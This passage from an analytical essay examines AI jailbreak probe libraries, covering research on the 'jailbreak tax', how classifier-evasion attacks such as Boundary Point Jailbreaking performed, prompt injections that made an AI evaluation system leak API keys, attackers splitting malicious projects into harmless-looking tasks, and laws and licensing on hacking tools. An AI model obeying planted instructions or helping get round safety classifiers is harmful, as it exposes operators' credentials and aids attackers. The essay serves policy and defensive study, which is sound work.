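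An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has no operator who can cut off their access. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic could therefore ban the consultant from using Claude to work on the software further, but could not shut the system down.

### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

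A probe library counts an attack as successful when the model stops refusing, but an attacker also needs the answer to be right. Instructions for making a weapon are difficult to check, even for an expert, so Nikolić and colleagues used questions with known answers instead. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, jailbroke the models, and checked whether their answers were correct.

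They also reworded school math problems to sound dangerous, for example by asking a model to add up bombs, so that its real safeguards would respond. To make sure strange wording wasn't causing mistakes, they wrote matching problems about harmless things such as unicorns, and kept a bomb problem only if the model could solve its unicorn version.

They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

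jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 90% of questions right but only 60% when jailbroken, it has lost a third of its accuracy, so the jailbreak tax is a third. The calculation leaves out refusals, so it measures only the quality of the answers the attacker receives.

Attacks that were equally good at stopping refusals varied enormously in how much they reduced the model's accuracy. Methods that have a second model rewrite the prompt, such as Tree of Attacks, reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, while filling the prompt with examples of the model complying reduced it very little. PyRIT includes both methods, so a user who chose between them by success rate alone could easily pick the one that gives useless answers.

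These experiments used Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are now old. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar experiments in 2026 with newer Claude models and 28 jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from outside testers paid to report them, government red-teamers in Britain and the United States, and published research. The team tested the models on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology.

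The average jailbreak tax, or loss of accuracy, was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 on its longest reasoning setting. Much of the difference came from jailbreaks that disguise a request with a cipher. A weak model may fail to decode the question and answer a different one, while a stronger model reads it easily. Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to reduce accuracy more. For PyRIT's users, these results suggest that each extra converter may make the answer worse.

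Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the jailbreaks could get past the classifiers that protect three of the Claude models. They used 25 harmful biology requests, so each request accounts for four percentage points.

| Attack | Requests that evaded the classifier | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| The next best, a prompt injection | Up to 84% | 10–14% |
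| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most other jailbreaks | Near zero | Varied |

Boundary Point Jailbreaking is an automated search for text that makes the classifier fail to flag the request that follows. The text has little effect on the model, so the answers stay good. Someone has to run the search against the classifier first, which takes expertise and repeated attempts that the operator may notice.

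Most of the known jailbreaks therefore failed against strong classifiers, but the best one worked very well. This is bad news for an unskilled attacker who depends on a collection of old prompts, but it is no reason to worry less about a skilled one. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

Their figures probably overstate what a casual attacker would get, because for each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score. Multiple-choice questions also measure only part of what an attacker needs, since a real project involves many steps and doesn't come with four answers to choose from. In an early experiment with a longer task that required tool use, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%.

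### Agents with passwords

A jailbroken chatbot can reveal a company's customer list only if it has had access to the list. Agents often have such access, and an attacker may be able to exploit it through prompt injection.

Microsoft's red team has combined several such attacks. In one operation, Bullwinkel and colleagues used prompt injections to find out which internal functions an application could run. They then planted instructions that made the application write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. They wrote the prompts by hand. PyRIT can deliver attacks like this, for example by emailing hidden instructions to a target or adding them to a web page. But someone still has to work out what a particular agent can do.

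Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that had previously stolen data from hotel booking and financial companies. The group planted instructions in an AI company's automated system for evaluating models, and the system disclosed its passwords and API keys. The group immediately began using those keys for further attacks. It then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days, with small changes for each. It was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model but failed.

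This looks much more like using an exploit framework. The attackers found one method that worked and repeated it across many targets, and success gave them credentials rather than a written answer.

The defender's advantages were also smaller. Anthropic could improve Claude for everyone, but its customer owned the evaluation system and had to repair it. If many companies build agents with the same weakness, each may have to fix its own, much as the owners of Windows machines had to patch BlueKeep. The model's operator may also struggle more to recognise the attack, because the requests come from a legitimate customer's account.

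A library of ready-made attacks on popular agents could therefore help attackers much more than a library of chatbot jailbreaks. Attackers would still have to adapt many of the attacks, since agents differ in what they read, which tools they can use and when they ask a person for permission. If most companies buy the same few agents, attackers will have less adapting to do.

### What the misuse reports describe

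OpenAI, Google and Anthropic regularly publish accounts of people misusing their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described attackers who added AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that attackers usually combined AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes used several models. The cases in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) were mostly scams and covert influence operations.

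Google's reports describe a shift towards more technical uses of AI by attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. In February, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers using AI to research their targets, deceive people and write malware more quickly. The group's next report, in May, described an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, which Google believed the attacker had developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that.

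*Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarizes Anthropic's findings on 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. The most common use, at 67.3% of the accounts, was writing malware and other attack tools.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic names a free attack tool called PentAGI, a framework in which AI agents carry out the stages of an attack on a computer network. At least two of the groups in the report used it or something like it. Anthropic's accounts of cyberattacks and biological research don't mention garak or PyRIT. PentAGI's purpose is much closer to Metasploit's because it helps its user break into machines, while garak and PyRIT only help with getting past a model's refusals.

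Attackers in Anthropic's cases often responded to those refusals by hiding a project's purpose and dividing it into small jobs that looked harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards were less effective when the developer spread the work over many short sessions. A group in Yemen used similar methods while developing guidance software for rockets, and Anthropic blocked many but not all of its requests. A library of jailbreak prompts would have been little help with this kind of deception, which depends on knowing how to break up a particular project.

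This evidence suggests that probe libraries are not an important tool for the attackers Anthropic has caught. But Anthropic picked these cases because they were unusual, and says they aren't typical of misuse. It may also have missed attackers whose jailbreaks worked. A user could find a jailbreak with garak, then paste it into an ordinary conversation, leaving no obvious sign of where it came from.

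The companies could investigate this themselves. Most of garak's fixed prompts are public, so an operator could search its records for them and check whether the accounts that sent them belonged to testers or later did something harmful. Comparing records from the weeks before and after garak added each prompt would be even better, and would resemble Microsoft's count of BlueKeep crashes. Prompts written by an attacking model would be harder to trace because they differ each time.

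### How a trial measures uplift

The most careful published experiment on how much language models help novices is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

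The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five laboratory tasks, without instructions or help from staff. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but with so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

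The other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The language-model group also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to the models would multiply success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

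The trial could rule out a very large effect, but it was too small to rule out a smaller one that would still be worrying. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the main tasks, almost three times the share that did. At the lower actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The companies had turned off their safety classifiers for the trial. If the classifiers were the main obstacle, a perfect jailbreak could have added little to what the novices in the language-model group already had. Even a perfect jailbreak would therefore probably have had only a modest effect on this kind of work in mid-2025. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Models have improved a great deal since, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Someone with more training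 might also have got more from the same models, which often produced incorrect DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to spot such mistakes.

Hong and colleagues compared language models with the internet, which a novice would otherwise use. This choice of comparison is the trial's most useful lesson for probe libraries. A trial of garak or PyRIT would similarly need a comparison group with access to the jailbreaks people share on forums.

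Suppose that 20% of participants can get a well-protected model to complete a forbidden task on their own, 50% can with jailbreaks from forums, and 55% can with both those jailbreaks and a probe library. The library then increases the success rate by a factor of only 1.1. Comparing the 55% with the 20% would make the library appear to almost triple the success rate, but most of that improvement was available without it.

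Such a trial need not involve anything dangerous. Researchers could use Nikolić and colleagues' method of training a model to refuse harmless questions, then see how many correct answers each group could extract. The main difficulty would be the sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 55%, the researchers would need almost 1,600 people in each group, about ten times as many as took part in the whole biology trial. They could recruit that many online, since nobody would need a laboratory.

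## How law, licences and vetted access separate testers from attackers

A tester and a criminal can run the same program, so a rule based only on the program can't separate them. Lawmakers have mostly relied on the person's intent instead. Companies have screened their customers or kept control of the accounts people need to use a product.

### The Budapest Convention

Many national laws on hacking tools follow the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on computer crime, which the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) reprints with its official commentary. Article 6 requires countries to outlaw making, selling, importing or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for crimes such as breaking into a computer or damaging its data. These acts are offences only if the person intends the program to be used for such a crime. Possessing such a program is an offence only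 with the same intent, and a country may choose to punish possession only when someone has more than one tool.

The drafters argued at length over dual-use tools. Some wanted to cover only programs designed exclusively for crime, but prosecutors could hardly ever have proved that. The drafters also rejected covering every program and letting the person's intent decide. They expected the word "primarily" to exclude most dual-use tools by itself. Article 6 also states that making or having a tool for authorised testing is not a crime.

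Countries can opt out of most of Article 6, but every member must ban the sale and distribution of passwords and access codes for criminal use. A stolen password has few uses in research, so this ban caused less difficulty.

### Germany's section 202c

Germany put Article 6 of the Budapest Convention into its criminal code in August 2007 as section 202c, but left out the word "primarily". The section punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing programs "whose purpose" is such a crime. The government's explanation broadened this further by adding that crime need not be the program's only purpose, and testers reasonably wondered whether Nmap was now illegal.

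Three people took the question to the Federal Constitutional Court. One managed a penetration-testing company that did its tests partly with malicious programs from anonymous hacker forums. Another taught computer science in Berlin and posted security tools, including Nmap, on a public web page. He had heard that a few students misused them. The third used Linux and feared that merely installing Nmap was a crime.

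In Bundesverfassungsgericht's *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the court refused to hear the complaints because the law did not threaten any of the three complainants. Its reasons may have helped testers more than a victory would have. The judges read "purpose" as the developer's aim for the program. That aim must also be visible, either in the program itself or in how the maker sells and advertises it. A program does not fall under the section merely because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. The judges noted that German counterfeiting law does refer to suitability, and that lawyers read even that term narrowly enough to exclude a good colour photocopier.

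This settled the cases of the lecturer and the Linux user, since neither had shown that Nmap's developers had criminal aims. The penetration tester's malware from forums probably had a criminal purpose, but he was not preparing a crime when he obtained it, because his clients had agreed to the attacks. The court suggested keeping thorough records of each client's permission.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht said that someone who freely posts a program with a criminal purpose on the internet may be guilty even if they intend it for legal work, because they can foresee that some strangers will misuse it and may have accepted that. The court did not consider Metasploit. Metasploit's stated purpose and documentation point to testing, which should keep it outside the offence, but publishing an exploit anonymously with a boast about breaking into companies would be much riskier.

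German researchers still complain about section 202c. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German Informatics Society, says that researchers can't learn to use hacking tools without slipping into illegality. That is hard to reconcile with the 2009 decision, which found no such risk for a lecturer who gave students the tools.

The case against section 202a, which bans unauthorised access itself, is more convincing. The section applies regardless of motive, so anyone who reports a flaw after getting past a company's security may be confessing to a crime. According to heise online's *Civil society exerts pressure to curb hacking penalties*, a programmer was convicted under this section in the Modern Solution case. Researchers could ask permission first, but Petersen and colleagues cite a study in which over half of the people responsible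 for the products did not reply. An independent researcher who tried something similar got replies from 15%.

In 2024, the German justice ministry proposed adding an exemption to section 202a to separate security research clearly from punishable conduct (BMJ, 2024). The draft deliberately left section 202c unchanged because, as heise online's *The new cybercriminal law* explains, someone preparing for legal research is not preparing a crime. Parliament had not passed a reform by August 2026, although the governing parties had promised legal certainty for researchers.

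### Britain's section 3A

The *Police and Justice Act 2006* added section 3A to Britain's Computer Misuse Act. Under the current text, in *Computer misuse offences*, it is a crime to make or supply any "article", including a program, intending it for computer crime, or to supply one "believing that it is likely" to be used that way. The law has no test of what a program was designed for. The maximum sentence is two years.

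At first, the law covered people who obtained a tool to supply it to a criminal, but not those who obtained it to commit crimes themselves. The *Serious Crime Act 2015* extended it to the second group, though possession alone is still not an offence.

The belief test is hard to apply to anyone who publishes a tool. If 10,000 people download a scanner and one in a thousand is a criminal, any given copy will very probably go to an honest user, but about ten criminals will have it. The Act doesn't specify whether misuse must be "likely" for each copy or across all of them.

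The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, tells prosecutors to consider what a tool does and whether the supplier thought about who would use it. It contrasts circulating a tool to "a closed and vetted list of IT security professionals" with posting it openly. They should also ask whether the developer made it solely for crime, whether it is on sale through legitimate channels, and whether many people use it legitimately. Mere suspicion that someone might misuse the tool is not enough.

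Critics immediately worried that open-source tools would fail the question about commercial sale, as Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reported. Nmap and Metasploit would do well on most of the other questions, since both have many legitimate users. A new proof of concept on GitHub might do badly, because it has no established users and its author has posted it publicly.

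The Crown Prosecution Service gives Lewys Martin as an example of a section 3A conviction, but he had done far more than publish a tool. He attacked the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and the Kent police, and received a two-year sentence for several offences together.

As in Germany, reformers are now more concerned with the law on access. The UK government announced in May 2026 that it would update the Computer Misuse Act through a National Security Bill. In a briefing quoted in the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, the government promised to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals". The campaign wants a legal defence for people who do security work in good faith, and told The Record that the test would be whether the bill provided a workable one.

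### Export controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among countries, including the United States, to control exports of weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members extended the controls to tools connected with "intrusion software", roughly meaning code that defeats a computer's protections to take data or change how programs run. They were trying to stop companies from selling surveillance and hacking systems to abusive governments.

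According to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, the export controls cover products that generate, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. That description fits an exploit framework better than it fits a single exploit.

The first American attempt to apply the controls, in 2015, drew wide criticism, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Releases Interim Final Rule on Export Controls for Cybersecurity Items*. Researchers often report flaws to companies abroad, and under a broad rule they might have needed an export licence to send the details. American officials took these objections back to the Wassenaar members and got the controls narrowed (DLA Piper, 2021). In 2017 the members excluded technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack.

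BIS, the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, put the revised controls into an interim rule in October 2021. The rule also gave general permission for many cybersecurity exports, except those involving certain countries, governments or malicious uses. After two delays, it took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

Export controls largely exclude free tools, because the Wassenaar lists exempt software in the public domain, meaning software that anyone may have and pass on. A company that sells an exploit framework abroad must therefore check the rules, but a programmer who publishes a similar one for everyone to use and share usually doesn't have to. British prosecutors, by contrast, treat open posting as a reason for suspicion.

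### GitHub's rules on exploit code

For most free exploits, the hosting website's rules matter more than any of these laws. In March 2021 the researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof of concept on GitHub for ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server. Microsoft had released a patch about a week earlier, but criminals were attacking thousands of unpatched servers. GitHub removed the code within hours.

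Many researchers objected that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had never been so quick to remove exploits for other companies' products. GitHub replied, correctly, that the flaw was recent and under active attack, but the site's rules did not clearly forbid such code.

GitHub published a draft policy that April, asked for comments and adopted a final version in June. The new rules explicitly allow dual-use security tools and research on exploits and malware. They forbid using GitHub to support an attack directly, for example by storing malware there for infected machines to download. If abuse of a dual-use project becomes very widespread, GitHub may restrict the abused copy to disrupt an attack in progress. It would normally require visitors to log in, and would remove the code only as a last resort. The owner can appeal.

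Under these rules, Jang's exploit would probably have stayed up unless attackers were fetching it directly from GitHub. The policy is sensible for a site that can't know why someone downloads a file, but it does almost nothing to stop a criminal who copies an exploit and runs it from somewhere else.

### Cobalt Strike and the limits of vetting

Selling a tool only to approved customers seems the obvious alternative to publishing it. Cobalt Strike is the best test of this approach because it has been on sale since 2012 and its makers have screened buyers. Testers use it to imitate a skilled intruder. Its main payload, Beacon, runs on a compromised machine and carries out commands from a server the tester controls.

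Despite the screening of buyers, criminals obtained copies of Cobalt Strike, removed the licence check and shared the cracked versions, and it became a standard tool of ransomware gangs. The screening may have delayed some criminals or raised their costs, but each leaked version needed cracking only once.

The owner, Fortra, then went to court over the cracked copies with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which hospitals share information about attacks. On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed them to disrupt the servers that criminals were using to run the software. The three linked cracked copies to at least 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries.

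Police followed in June 2024 with Operation Morpheus, which Britain's National Crime Agency led and Europol coordinated. In one week they reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them.

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra has an obvious interest in that figure, and it counts only the copies that investigators could see, so some criminals may have hidden their servers better. Others had switched to different tools. Microsoft reported in 2022 that attackers were adopting Sliver, a free program with similar functions, and a cracked version of Brute Ratel, another vetted product, circulated that same year after a leak. The fall in illicit copies is probably real, but showing that it reduced crime would require counting attacks with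 the substitutes too.

Fortra's closed licence gave it one advantage in court, because it could argue that every cracked copy infringed its copyright, without first proving what the user meant to do with it. Rapid7 can't make that argument about Metasploit, since the BSD licence lets anyone copy the program.

### Permission to probe a hosted model

With hosted AI models, the provider sets the terms for testing. OpenAI's terms have forbidden users from bypassing its safety measures, and its usage policies of January 2024 made an exception for red-teaming that OpenAI supports. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy banned jailbreaks meant to produce harmful output unless Anthropic had authorised them. Someone who runs garak against either company's models without permission may therefore break a contract, even if they pay for every request and report what they find.

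The usual penalty is a suspended account. For an academic who studies several models, that can end a project and cut off access for unrelated work.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow company rules on disclosure (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for that research (a technical safe harbour). More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

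A criminal could claim to be a researcher. The legal promise not to sue researchers handles this fairly well, because a company can check afterwards whether the person reported the flaw and avoided harming anyone. The technical promise not to suspend their accounts is harder to apply, because the provider sees the hostile prompts long before it sees a report. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers a fair appeal.

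Some companies have made promises of the first kind. OpenAI extended its legal protection to some research on model vulnerabilities after seeing an early draft of the proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. These promises are voluntary and bind only the companies that make them.

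American law gives researchers partial protection. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer crime statute for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing. It was also written for research into security flaws, so it may not cover someone who tests whether a model gives racist answers.

Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids people to break digital locks on protected works, but the Librarian of Congress considers exemptions every three years. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to let researchers bypass the safeguards on generative AI models to study bias, and others wanted it to cover a wider range of harmful behaviour. The Librarian refused in October 2024, after the Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' main problems, such as suspended accounts, came from the companies' control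 of their own services and not from section 1201. An exemption would not have restored anyone's account, so the refusal probably made little practical difference to researchers.

### Vetted access to AI hacking skills

The strongest AI models raise the same issue as Cobalt Strike, since a model that finds and exploits flaws for a tester would do the same for an attacker. Anthropic therefore limited Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 to selected partners. In February 2026 OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which people verify their identity and companies apply on behalf of their security teams. In April it offered the most closely vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests.

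These companies have a large advantage over Fortra because the model stays on their computers. Customers receive only its answers, so there is nothing to crack unless someone steals the model. The provider can also watch how a customer uses the model and close the account, neither of which Fortra could do once a copy of its software had leaked.

However, the hacktivist and the covert platform for life scientists in Anthropic's misuse reports both gained access through other people's accounts or false identities, and a vetted account would be worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. Verifying someone's identity also doesn't establish what they will do with their access.

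Vetting also delays or excludes some defenders. A bank can apply and wait for approval, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may not know the scheme exists, and people in some countries can't join at all. Metasploit's supporters valued it partly because they could use it without approval.

### What still applies once a probe library is public

Law, licences and vetted access use different criteria to separate testers from attackers, but none treats possession of a tool alone as proof of bad intent. They also differ in whether they still have an effect after thousands of people have downloaded a copy.

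| Control | What it acts on | Effect on a public probe library |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6 and section 202c | The tool's purpose and the person's intent | Little on a testing tool |
| Section 3A | The supplier's intent or belief, or the user's intent | Can reach a criminal user |
| Export controls | Who receives the product, and where | Little, since published software is exempt |
| GitHub's rules | Use of the site in an attack | Can restrict one copy |
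| Vetted sale | The buyer's identity | None |
| A provider's terms | Permission to test | Apply to each scan of its models |
| Vetted AI access | The user's identity | None on the library, but limits which models it can reach |

The laws on tools also fit language models poorly. Section 202c and Article 6 cover preparing for crimes such as unauthorised access. Someone who logs in to a chatbot with their own account and gets it to write something forbidden has not obviously gained unauthorised access. They may have broken the provider's terms, or another law if they then use the answer in a crime.

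Prompt injection against an agent is closer to an ordinary break-in. Under the Council of Europe commentary, sending an email to a system does not count as access. But if hidden instructions in the email make the agent hand over passwords and the attacker uses them, the attacker has gained access in any normal sense. A collection of attacks written for particular agents could therefore raise the same legal questions as an exploit framework, and its developers would have good reason to document that they wrote it for authorised tests.

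The provider's control of accounts is currently the most practical restriction on garak and PyRIT, because a provider can stop a scan the same day without proving anything in court. When someone runs either tool against an open-weight model at home, the only remaining restriction is criminal law, and the police are unlikely to hear of it until the person uses the results against somebody else.
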